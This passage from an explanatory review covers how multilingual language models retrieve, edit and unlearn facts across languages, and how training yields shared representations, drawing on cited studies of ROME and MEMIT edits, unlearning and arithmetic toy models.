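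| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 56% | 39% | 55% |

The English name does not contain the answer, so these gains come from facts that the model could already retrieve with a better subject. Patching experiments by Fierro and colleagues showed that an English request works on subjects in other languages, but left open whether requests in other languages work on English subjects. With the replacement method they do, and average accuracy was higher than with the original names in all 12 models.

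### Reaching a fact through another language

In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (June 2026), Diskind, Trainin and colleagues showed that larger models can also recover facts by working through a question in another language. The researchers tested two versions each of Gemini and GPT-4o, along with Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. They instructed each model, in the language of the question, to translate the question, answer it in the other language and translate the answer back. They compared this with answering directly, using ECLeKTic and the multilingual facts that Ifergan and colleagues had collected for their editing experiments.

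| Method | Gain on ECLeKTic | Gain on general facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 6 points | 7 points |
| Going through English | 9 points | 12 points |
| Going through a language the model chooses after considering where the fact comes from | 15 points | 16 points |

The last method reached 53% on ECLeKTic, which implies that direct answers were right about 38% of the time. Having the model use the language of the original Wikipedia article scored slightly lower, at 51%. Diskind and colleagues also report that consistency improved more than the higher accuracy alone would explain.

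They attribute most of the gain to the change of language, because reasoning in the original language helped much less. The comparison is not quite even, since a model that considers where a fact comes from may give itself useful hints about the subject. The English route is a cleaner test, and there the change of language adds three to five points beyond what reasoning alone adds. Performance also improves on general facts, which have Wikipedia articles in every language tested, so a model can fail to retrieve a fact in a language even when it has probably seen it in that language.

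Additional training can also reduce inconsistency, but teaching a model to choose consistently among given options does not always improve its recall of the facts. Von Rad and colleagues compared several training methods on PolyFact. One method, DCO, trains the model to distribute probability over the answers in the same way in every language. It raised the share of facts that Qwen 2.5 7B got right in all 12 languages from 5.3% to 11.8%, but Qwen became no better at answering KLAR questions without options. Their own method, which rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when all 12 are right, raised the PolyFact share only to 7.7% but improved KLAR accuracy by 8 to 9 points.

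### What a disagreement can establish

A disagreement by itself does not reveal which step went wrong. For a question that a model gets right in English and wrong in Korean, further tests can narrow down the cause:

| Result | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| The right answer leads in the middle layers and loses in the last ones | turning the object into a Korean word |
| Adding the subject's English name corrects the answer | forming the subject |
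| Korean examples about other subjects correct the answer | recognising the request |
| None of these | retrieval, or a fact that the model can reach only from English |

The first three results are compatible with a single shared operator, because the operator may receive a poorly formed subject or later layers may express its output badly. The categories can overlap, since a weak subject state may yield an object that scores only slightly above the alternatives in the middle layers and easily falls below them later.

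A late decoding error cannot explain every missing fact, because it can occur only if the model has already retrieved the object. In many of the failures in Llama 3.2 3B, there was no sign of the object until the last few layers, if at all. A fault confined to the last layers also would not explain why a recall vector at layer 3 or an English name in the question corrects so many answers.

The case for separate storage or separate operators depends on the cases in the fourth row of the table, which no published study counts separately. Even if every remedy failed, that would be weak evidence, since a better remedy might work. Getting the same answer in two languages doesn't show that they share storage or operators either, because a model can learn the same fact separately in each language.

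## What happens when a fact is edited in one language and queried in another

Researchers can test for shared storage more directly by changing a fact inside the model. If the model uses the same weights to answer English and Hindi questions about the capital of France, then changing those weights through an English prompt should also change the Hindi answer. In this example, English is the edit language, Hindi is the query language, and edit transfer is how well the change carries over. In most experiments, edits transfer fairly well between languages that share a script and poorly between languages that don't. Whether poor transfer means that the model stores facts separately for those languages depends on what the editing methods do to the weights.

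### How ROME changes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the MLP in one layer as a lookup table. The first half of the MLP turns the state at a token into a long vector, the key *k*. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix *W* to get the value *Wk*, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

Suppose an experimenter wants the model to answer that the capital of France is Rome. ROME works in four steps:

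1. It puts various texts in front of "France", records the key at the last token of the name each time, and averages these keys to get *k*₁.
2. It searches for a value, *v*₁, that makes the model answer "Rome" when the MLP outputs it at that position.
3. It computes the residual, *r*₁ = *v*₁ − *Wk*₁, which is the difference between the value the model needs and the one it has.
4. It changes *W* so that *k*₁ now gives *v*₁, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

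Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, write the change as

Δ*W* = *r*₁(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and using its inverse reduces the change in directions that many other keys use. Multiplying a column of numbers by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

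Multiplying Δ*W* by *k*₁ gives exactly *r*₁. For the key of the same subject in another language, *k*₂, the result is *αr*₁, where

*α* = *k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₂ / *k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁

The second language always receives the English residual, scaled by how similar its key is to the English key. In this invented example, keys and values have two numbers each, and *C* is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. The residual is (−5, 5), which lowers PARIS and raises ROME. With the English key (2, 1), the formula gives Δ*W* = [−2, −1; 2, 1].

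| Language | Key for FRANCE | Change in the value | *α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1) | (−5, 5) | 1 |
| German | (1, 0) | (−2, 2) | 0.4 |
| Hindi | (−1, 2.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 |

German receives 40% of the change and Hindi 4%, which would probably be too little to alter the Hindi answer.

MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers and uses the best compromise between the edits. AlphaEdit takes MEMIT's change and removes the part that would affect the directions existing keys use most.

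### Which edits carry over

Ifergan and colleagues used these methods to distinguish between answering consistently across languages and storing a fact in a form the languages share. Their dataset has about 35,000 Wikidata facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three phrasings of each relation in every language. For each language, they took 500 facts that a model answered correctly and edited the model to replace each fact's object with a false one of the same kind, such as another city. They then checked whether the model gave the false answer in the other languages.

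These are the results for ROME in Mistral 7B. They cover only facts that the researchers had successfully changed in the edit language, and show how often the model gave the new answer, averaged over the phrasings in the query language:

| Edit language | English | French | Russian | Bulgarian | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 42% | 10% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| French | 70% | 69% | 16% | 13% | 1% | 2% |
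| Russian | 26% | 20% | 52% | 40% | 3% | 1% |
| Bulgarian | 21% | 20% | 53% | 69% | 5% | 3% |
| Hindi | 6% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 35% | 0% |
| Chinese | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Edits transferred mainly between languages that share a script. Edits made in Russian often changed the Bulgarian answer and edits made in French often changed the English one, but almost no edits transferred between English and Hindi or Chinese. Results from ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning on a single example correlated at 0.87, so the pattern does not come from one method. Edits in Hindi and Chinese also carried over poorly to other phrasings in the same language, so weak edits may partly explain why they rarely transferred to other languages.

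Most of the models often gave matching answers in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, but edits seldom transferred between these languages. Across pairs with different scripts, BLOOM 7B gave the right answer in the second language for 36% of the facts it knew in the first, but MEMIT edits transferred only 8.4% of the time. Edits therefore transferred for at most about a quarter of the facts BLOOM knew in both languages. For same-script pairs in Mistral, the figures were 54.7% and 37.6%, which puts the same upper limit at about 70%.

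The transfer figures have a weakness, because Ifergan and colleagues selected facts that the model knew in the edit language but not necessarily in the query language. If Mistral cannot name the capital of France in Hindi, an English edit is unlikely to make it write the false answer in Hindi. The answer also had to match exactly, which favours languages that the model writes well. That could help explain why edits transferred from Russian to English (26%) more often than from English to Russian (10%). Ifergan and colleagues suggest instead that facts are represented more robustly in Latin-script languages because these dominate the training text.

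Transfer within a script may also depend more on spelling than on meaning. "Bach" and "Leipzig" are spelled the same in English, French and Italian. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, so identical spelling should produce similar keys in these languages whether or not the model links the concept BACH across them. Ifergan and colleagues also suspect that tokenization contributes to the script effect. Birth and death years, which many languages write with the same digits, transferred well, as did relations with few possible answers, such as continents. Cities and people's names transferred less well.

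More training in a second language increased transfer, but it remained low. Hebrew-Mistral, a version of Mistral trained further on English and Hebrew text, showed 6% transfer from English to Hebrew and 10% from Hebrew to English, several times more than the original model.

### The directions of Chinese and English edits

Most benchmarks for editing across languages translate English facts, so they include people and places that a model may rarely have met in other languages. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, began with Chinese. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 write questions on topics such as Chinese literature and history, together with English versions, and checked the results by hand. The benchmark has 1,010 facts. With MEMIT, they changed 1,000 of these at once in Llama 3 8B and measured what share of the answer's tokens matched the new answer:

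| Edit language | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 20% |
| English | 44% | 75% |
| Both | 63% | 73% |

The 44% score on Chinese questions after English edits probably reflects little transfer. With another editor, PMET, the model scored 42–43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited in, even when the questions were in that language. Those edits evidently had little effect, so these scores are probably close to what the model gets by chance overlap with the new answers. By that standard, MEMIT's edits barely transferred in either direction.

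Hu and colleagues then compared the weight changes at layer 12. They flattened each matrix of changes into a vector and found that the Chinese and English vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between 0.027 and 0.042 for batches of 1 to 1,000 edits. When they edited in both languages together, the change was almost the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They conclude that the model stores knowledge from the two languages in separate subspaces.

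The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Each edit combines a residual with a key, so for a single fact the similarity of two edits is a product:

cos(Δ*W*₁, Δ*W*₂) = cos(*r*₁, *r*₂) × cos(*C*⁻¹*k*₁, *C*⁻¹*k*₂)

If the two residuals had a cosine similarity of 0.3 and the two adjusted keys had one of 0.1, the edits would have a similarity of 0.03, although neither pair is that close to perpendicular. Some additivity also follows from MEMIT's formula, which sums a contribution from each fact and adjusts for overlap between the keys. Interpreting the cosine similarity would require the same figure for edits made through two Chinese phrasings of one fact.

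### How much of an edit reaches another language

Verma and colleagues studied keys and residuals separately. They edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and tested the edits in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese on translated versions of two standard datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. Their main score, efficacy, is the share of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one after the edit. The model does not have to produce the new answer. For edits made in English to Llama, efficacy was:

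| Query language | ROME, zsRE | ROME, CounterFact | AlphaEdit, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 51% | 97% |
| German | 83% | 73% | 90% |
| Hindi | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Urdu | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Chinese | 51% | 34% | 58% |

MEMIT reached only 5% on CounterFact in English, so its failures in other languages are weak evidence about whether edits transfer. ROME also did poorly on CounterFact in English, scoring lower than it did in German.

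Efficacy can look respectable when nothing has transferred, because it includes cases where the new answer was already more probable before the edit. Verma and colleagues also report how far each edit shifted the log of the ratio between the new answer's probability and the old one's. This measure starts from the model's preference before the edit, and it allows a comparison with edits made in the query language itself. For ROME on zsRE in Llama, the shifts were:

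| Query language | Edit in English | Edit in the query language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| German | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Hindi | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Urdu | 0.01 | 1.36 |
| Chinese | −0.02 | 1.09 |

A shift of 0.94 multiplies the ratio by about 2.6, while a shift of 0.05 raises it by 5%. English edits therefore had almost no effect on answers in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese, although ROME could change those answers when the edits were made with prompts in the same language. Gemma showed the same pattern with ROME.

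Hindi and Urdu are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts. Edits in Hindi shifted the Urdu ratio by only 0.06, and edits in Urdu shifted the Hindi ratio by 0.08. This agrees with the script effect that Ifergan and colleagues found, and suggests that closely related grammar and vocabulary are not enough for an edit to transfer.

AlphaEdit on Gemma is an exception. English edits on CounterFact produced shifts of 13.8 in English and 6.1 to 12.6 in the other languages, where they had a larger effect than edits made in those languages. This may be real transfer, but an edit that merely destroys the model's preference for the old answer also counts as a large shift, and on zsRE AlphaEdit did not move Gemma's English answers in the right direction.

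In Llama, the keys explain part of the failure. The share of an English edit that reached the German key, *α*, peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 at every layer. Editing many facts together made the failure worse, because a Hindi key then received more of the changes intended for other facts. With MEMIT, this interference was 8 to 20 times as large as the intended signal in Hindi and Urdu, compared with 4 to 5 times in German.

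### When the change points the wrong way

A similar key is not enough if the other language needs a different change. Verma and colleagues therefore also ran ROME in the query language to find the residual it would need, *r*₂. What the English edit fails to supply is the gap

*g* = *r*₂ − *αr*₁

They split *r*₂ into a part parallel to the English residual and a part perpendicular to it, *r*₂ = *γr*₁ + *r*⊥. Substituting this gives *g* = (*γ* − *α*)*r*₁ + *r*⊥, and since the two parts are perpendicular,

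|*g*|² / |*r*₁|² = (*γ* − *α*)² + |*r*⊥|² / |*r*₁|²

Suppose that *r*₁ = (10, 0), *r*₂ = (3, 9) and *α* = 0.1. Then *γ* is 0.3 and *r*⊥ is (0, 9). The English edit supplies (1, 0), which leaves a gap of (2, 9):

| *α* | Supplied | Gap | Parallel term | Perpendicular term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | (2, 9) | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | (3, 0) | (0, 9) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | (10, 0) | (−7, 9) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.30 |

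Better-matched keys can remove the parallel term, but no value of *α* affects the perpendicular term, because the English edit has no component in that direction. If the keys are too similar, the edit overshoots and the gap grows.

In Llama, the perpendicular part dominated the gap in all four languages. Its length was about 0.9 times that of the English residual at layers 16–20, where the total gap was smallest. The choice of layer explains only some of this, because when Verma and colleagues chose the layer with the smallest perpendicular part, out of seven, for each of 82 facts, its relative length still averaged 0.77–0.80. They also tried to predict the query-language residual from the English one with a linear map, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method, but none explained more than 4% of its variation at layer 20. They note that this result applies only to corrections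 based on the residual alone, so a correction that also used the keys or the prompt might do better.

The most informative control compares translations with other English wordings of the same fact. It covers 21 facts. The angles between the two residuals are calculated here from the average values in the other columns:

| Compared with the original English prompt | *γ* | Perpendicular part | Angle |
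|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.72 | 52° |
| English, with subject and object reversed | 0.52 | 0.83 | 58° |
| German | 0.59 | 0.83 | 54° |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 1.03 | 69° |
| Hindi | 0.23 | 0.94 | 76° |
| Urdu | 0.19 | 0.92 | 78° |

Even an English paraphrase needs a change that is largely perpendicular to the one for the original prompt. The angle between the German and original English changes is hardly larger than the angle for the paraphrase, and German's larger perpendicular part comes mainly from a longer residual. Hindi, Urdu and Chinese need clearly different changes, so language matters for them. But the perpendicular part as a whole does not measure the distance between languages, since the English paraphrase alone produces about three-quarters of the Hindi figure.

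Such differences could arise for at least two reasons unrelated to storage. ROME's search finds one value that produces the new answer, but quite different values might work equally well. The search also targets a different word in each language, so *r*₁ has to promote the English name of the new object and *r*₂ the Hindi one.

The size of the gap only weakly predicts how much better editing in the query language works than editing in English. Verma and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22 between the two.

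### Aligning the languages before the edit

If mismatched keys were the main obstacle, bringing them together before the edit should help. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned layers 16–25 of Llama so that the MLP states for a subject and its translation became more alike than those for different subjects, then repeated the English ROME edits on CounterFact. In this table, the total gap is calculated from their average values with the formula above and expressed as a length:

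| Query language | *α* | Perpendicular part | Total gap | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 73% → 61% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 50% → 50% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 47% → 59% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 34% → 40% |

The training made the keys far more similar, but efficacy rose only in Urdu and Chinese, stayed the same in Hindi and fell in German. Accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, dropped by 4 to 8 points in every language. Verma and colleagues conclude that matching keys are necessary but not sufficient, because the perpendicular part of the residual remains.

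The gap does not explain the pattern across languages, however. It grew most in Hindi and Urdu, yet efficacy rose by 12 points in Urdu. In German, the gap shrank slightly and efficacy fell by 11 points. In all four languages, *α* ended up well above *γ*, so the edits overshot the parallel change that a native edit would have made. Overshooting need not affect efficacy, since a large change in roughly the right direction can still rank the new answer above the old one. The results show that more of an edit transfers when the keys are similar, but they do not establish that the perpendicular part causes the remaining edits to fail.

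### The place of the edit and the place of the fact

All these experiments observe the effect of a change that researchers wrote into the model, not what happens to the original fact. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is not necessarily the best layer at which to edit it. The editing method determines where the change is written, and the model may store the original fact elsewhere.

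ROME adds Δ*W* to a layer's existing weights so that the English key for FRANCE produces a new value, but it does not delete the old association. If the Hindi key is very different, the edit barely changes the layer's output for the Hindi question, and the model can still retrieve PARIS from wherever it is stored, even from a store that English questions normally use too. In that case, the edit's failure to transfer to Hindi would reflect language-specific access to a shared fact rather than separate storage.

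The paraphrase control supports this reading. Two English wordings of a fact require changes about 52° apart, yet few people would conclude that the model stores the fact separately for each wording. Patching also supports it, since Fierro and colleagues found that a request formed from English words can extract the right object from a Korean or Arabic subject. Verma and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out shared representations.

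Successful transfer also leaves it unclear whether the two languages shared the original fact. An English edit may change the French answer because "Bach" is spelled the same in both languages and therefore produces similar keys at the edited layer. The languages then share the new fact, even if they stored the old one separately.

The objection has limits, because if Hindi merely joined English at a somewhat later layer, *α* should rise there, but in Llama it stayed below 0.08 for Hindi throughout. If storage is shared, the languages must meet somewhere the editing experiments did not test, such as in the attention heads or at the last token of the question. This is possible, since Geva and colleagues found that attention heads often extract the object in English models, but the editing experiments provide no evidence for it. On their own, they show that models use different MLP keys to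 retrieve facts about a subject in languages with different scripts.

### Removing facts instead of replacing them

Unlearning methods try to make a model lose a fact rather than override it, so they give more direct evidence about how facts are stored. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and also wrote the Chinese and Hindi versions in Latin letters. They used one language to remove the facts and tested the model in the others. The main comparisons used Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23.

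Most of the methods raise the model's error on the unwanted answers or train it to prefer other outputs. Several of these failed even when both the removal and the test were in English, so their failure across languages is uninformative. UNLEARN, an earlier method by the same researchers, identifies the directions in the weights that matter most for the unwanted facts, separates them from directions that other tasks need, and removes them. Only UNLEARN passed TOFU's statistical test for forgetting across languages, although forgetting was weaker in Hindi and Chinese.

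Script, as well as language, seems to affect how far forgetting spreads. Removing facts through English caused more forgetting in romanised Hindi (written in Latin letters) than in Hindi written in Devanagari, its usual script. Removing them through romanised Hindi also affected Devanagari Hindi more than removing them through English did. Forgetting spread better from English to other languages than in the opposite direction, whereas Ifergan and colleagues' edits moved into English more easily than out of it. This difference may come from the tests, since an edit transfers only if the model writes the new answer in the query language, while forgetting requires no new answer.

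When Lizzo and Heck removed the facts using every language but one, forgetting in the remaining language improved in every case. This suggests that removal is more likely to reach a component shared by all languages when it uses several of them. Similarly, Dumas and colleagues got a clearer representation of a concept by averaging over languages.

The most relevant experiment divides the directions that UNLEARN finds into a subspace shared across languages and a remainder specific to each. Removing the shared subspace harmed all languages, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. The first result is evidence against separate copies of each fact, because then removing a shared subspace should not harm every language. The second is evidence against a single copy with only one route to it, since removing a language-specific part should then not affect one language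 selectively. Together, the results fit a common store that each language reaches partly through its own weights, which is also the explanation suggested by the objection to the editing results.

Removing the shared directions might instead lower performance in every language because they support a general ability to answer questions of this kind. The drop would then not show where the model stores the facts. To rule this out, an experiment would have to show that the removal does not affect similar questions about other authors in any language. The facts are also unusual because the models learned them through fine-tuning on short, uniform questions. Models may store facts differently when those facts appear thousands of times in ordinary training text, mostly in English.

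A small change to the editing test could better separate access from storage. An experimenter could use ROME with an English prompt to change the model's capital of France from Paris to Rome, then ask for the capital in Hindi but write "France" in Latin letters. Liu and colleagues inserted English names in a similar way to improve recall. This should bring the key closer to the English one, which the experimenter can check by measuring *α*. If the model then answered with the Hindi word for Rome, the two languages would share the steps after the key, and the usual failure would lie in how the Hindi name leads to the fact. If it still answered with the Hindi word for Paris despite a high *α*, the languages would differ at some later step.

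## How training produces shared representations

Training a model to predict the next token does not directly reward it for having one representation of FRANCE instead of one per language. English and Hindi text have few tokens in common, yet the patching results and the tests on heads and neurons suggest that models share a good deal of their internal representations across languages. There are several possible reasons.

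### Candidate causes

The simplest explanation for sharing is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of weights for all its languages, so a single capital-of operator shared across languages leaves more room for everything else. This explains why sharing would be useful, but not how training links "France" to the Hindi name for France.

Overlapping tokens could link the languages. Digits, names and loan words often look the same in two languages, so the model starts from the same embedding in both. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) cites studies in which shared tokens improved transfer between languages, and others in which transfer persisted after experimenters reduced or removed the overlap.

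Some training text also connects languages directly. If a web page contains a sentence and its translation, or switches language halfway through, a model can predict the page better by connecting the two languages. EuroLLM's early parallel text mostly paired other languages with English, yet shared concepts appeared in the model about as soon as it could translate.

The last candidate explanation is that texts in different languages describe the same world. English and Hindi sentences mention the same countries, with the same capitals and neighbours. A model that learns these relations in both languages has to represent two structures of the same shape, and it might use one set of weights for both.

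Ordinary training data contain all these influences at once. To separate them, researchers build artificial languages, compare separately trained models or change the training text.

### Why some relations leave the match open

Riemenschneider and Frank propose that relations help a model learn which words in two languages correspond. Their experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 4, for example, 3 + 4 = 2.

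Suppose that two languages have different words for these five numbers, and that a model is trained only on sums in each language. The sums do not determine which word matches which. If every number is replaced by its double, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true, and the same holds for every other sum. A model could therefore match "one" in the first language with "two" in the second without contradicting any of the sums.

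There is a further freedom because the models have separate vectors for a number as an input and as an answer. Raising both inputs by 1 raises their sum by 2, so all the sums stay true if the answers are raised by 2 as well. Other relations allow fewer changes:

| Original equation | Every number doubled | Inputs raised by 1, answers by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 1, true | 2 + 3 = 0, true |
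| 4 − 4 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0, true | 0 − 0 = 2, false |
| max(2, 3) = 3 | max(4, 1) = 1, false | max(3, 4) = 0, false |

For a prime number *p* of numbers, the changes that preserve addition are

input *x* → *kx* + *δ*, answer *x* → *kx* + 2*δ*

where *k* can be anything from 1 to *p* − 1 and *δ* anything from 0 to *p* − 1. This gives *p*(*p* − 1) possible matches, or 20 for five numbers.

In subtraction, the shift cancels:

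(*ka* + *δ*) − (*kb* + *δ*) = *k*(*a* − *b*)

Any number minus itself is 0, so the answer 0 always stays 0, but the other answers can still change places. The maximum depends on the order of the numbers, and only the correct match preserves that order.

The same reasoning applies to facts. If a model had learned only which city is the capital of which country, it could match FRANCE with ITALY as long as it also matched PARIS with ROME. Facts about borders, currencies and official languages would rule out most such mismatches.

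### One arithmetic in two languages

Riemenschneider and Frank trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic with 113 numbers in two languages. Each language had its own tokens, even for the equals sign, and the two languages shared only the transformer between the input and output vectors. They trained the models on 30% of the number pairs. For each set of relations, they analysed 20 models that were at least 98% accurate on the remaining pairs in both languages.

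For every answer, the researchers averaged the states at the equals sign in each language, subtracted that language's overall average, and compared the two languages by cosine similarity. They also tested whether the model's answer to a problem in one language could be read using the other language's 113 number tokens, by checking which of those tokens scored highest. Guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

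| Relations in training | Possible matches | Answers they fix | Cosine, all answers | Cosine, answer 0 | Readable, all answers | Readable, answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1% | 2% |
| Addition, taught as two tasks | 12,656 | none | 0.00 | −0.08 | 1% | 6% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 2% | 78% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1% | 66% |
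| Addition and maximum | 1 | all | 0.84 | 0.88 | 13% | 27% |

Training on subtraction aligned only 0. Numbers aligned broadly when training included a task of finding the maximum. Adding a second copy of the addition task had almost no effect, so extra training examples alone do not explain the difference.

Another control used 20 new models trained only on addition, with no added relation. Within each language, each number had the same vector as an input and as an output. The match between the languages' numbers therefore had to be the same for inputs and answers, which ruled out the shift and meant that 0 had to match 0. As predicted, the answer 0 could be read in the other language in 86% of cases, and other answers in only 1%.

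In the models trained on addition alone, answers varied mainly along eight to ten directions in the residual stream, and these directions were still nearly the same for both languages. Their overlap score was 0.94, compared with 0.21 for random directions. Removing the eight main directions found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points, while removing eight directions taken from a separately trained model lowered it by only 0.1 points. However, the models arranged the answers differently along the shared directions in each language.

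This result weakens one argument that languages share representations of facts. Lizzo and Heck found that removing a subspace common to several languages harmed all of them, which seemed to be evidence against separate copies of each fact. In the addition models, removing a common subspace also harms both languages, even though the two languages' representations of individual numbers do not correspond.

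The alignment also affected what the models could transfer between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank trained one classifier to recognise sums equal to 0 and another to recognise sums equal to 1. They trained each classifier in one language and tested it in the other, where guessing gives 50%. For models trained on addition alone, both classifiers scored 49%. For models trained on addition and subtraction, the classifier for 0 scored 81% and the one for 1 scored 52%. For models trained on addition and the maximum, they scored 78% and 77%.

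The broad alignment from the maximum may be less exact than a cosine of 0.84 suggests. If both languages arrange their answers from small to large along a common direction, then 50 in one language will also resemble 60 in the other. That would explain why only 13% of answers were readable. A classifier that had learned to recognise small numbers could also detect many sums equal to 1. Comparing the cosines of matching numbers with those of neighbouring numbers would show how precise the alignment is. The results for 0 are stronger evidence because they are specific to the one number that the hypothesis predicts.

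Even when a relation allows only one match, the model could answer perfectly in every condition with separate representations, because each language has its own output tokens. Something else must therefore favour reuse, perhaps the strong penalty on large weights during training. Limited capacity may lead the model to reuse its weights, and the relations may determine which numbers are represented together.

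### Models that never saw a second language

Researchers can also study the influence of the world by comparing separately trained models, which share no weights that could favour reuse. Zhou and colleagues used Goldfish models, each trained on about 1,000 MB of text in a single language. An audit of the training text for nine languages found that at most 0.1% of the lines in the non-English sets were English, so parallel or mixed-language text is unlikely to explain much of the similarity between the models.

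For the patching test, the researchers wrote prompts about 30 countries and their capitals in English, French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They took the English model's state at the last token of a country's name, applied the rotation they had fitted on translated sentences, and replaced another country's state in the target model with the result. They patched every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. The 30 countries form 870 ordered pairs of a donor and a receiving country.

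Three alternatives served as comparisons for the rotated state. A state from the target model gave an upper limit. An unrotated English state tested whether the coordinates already matched. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states tested whether any similar disturbance would have the same effect.

Across the five target languages, rotated states raised the probability of the donor country's capital for 66–85% of pairs, compared with 76–98% for the target model's own states. Random vectors did so about half the time, and unrotated states less often. These figures count any rise, so they don't measure how often the model's answer switched. The researchers chose the starting layer for each language partly because the rotation worked well there. With the start fixed at layer 2, the success rate from English to German was 80% rather than 85%.

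The same rotation also worked on other relations. These are success rates for English states in the German model:

| Relation | German state | Rotated English state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| City to country | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Country to continent | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Landmark to city | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Work to author | 55% | 47% | 17% |

*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that states from one Goldfish model can steer another without a fitted map, most strongly in early and intermediate layers. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that unrotated states did no better than random vectors on capitals. The two studies used different tests, but unrotated states should have done better if the models needed no map.

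Convergence between separate models implies that English and German text can independently lead to similar arrangements of country representations. Similar arrangements inside one multilingual model are therefore weak evidence that the model has transferred what it learned from one language to the other. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a substantial part of the sharing in multilingual models comes from this kind of convergence.

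A multilingual model may still give the two languages different coordinates. The rotation worked because the researchers used translated sentences to match English states with German ones. A multilingual model has to learn these correspondences during training, and Riemenschneider and Frank's addition models did not learn them even though their languages used the same subspace. Convergence may make sharing easier, since two structures of the same shape can use the same operator once they are aligned.

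### Training with and without English

Alternatively, languages may share representations only because one dominant language draws the others towards it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by varying the share of English in the training text. They trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese web text. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. They trained a fifth model on the same four languages at 25% each, with no English.

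The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLPs with features, as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used equal amounts of text from each language so that the features would not favour English. For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each language and converted the counts into shares *p*₁ to *p*₅. Its multilingual score is

−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₅ log *p*₅)

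scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In all the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore do not require a dominant language, at least in small models. Raising the English share of the training mixture increased the overlap between English features and those of other languages from 77% to 84%.

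Harrasse and colleagues' comparison varied the mixture of languages but left other possible causes of sharing in place, so it does not fully support their claim that the shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture. All the models used one tokenizer for all five languages, so digits, names and word pieces common to French and German could still connect the languages. A feature can also score highly because it responds to something general, such as the start of a sentence, without representing a concept. The researchers traced the features behind individual predictions and found multilingual groups in the middle layers for words such as the names of seasons, but these are selected examples.

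Harrasse and colleagues also trained 4-layer models on children's stories translated into all five languages. In these models, scores were similar at every layer. They suggest that scores rise and fall across layers only in models above a minimum size. Depth could matter because a model needs layers to get from words to concepts and back, but the different training text could also explain the result.

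The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though its developers had balanced the languages. The model partly used its first layers, up to layer 3, to put the words back together. In a 12-layer model, that leaves fewer layers that can use what Arabic shares with the other languages.

### Removing facts from the training text

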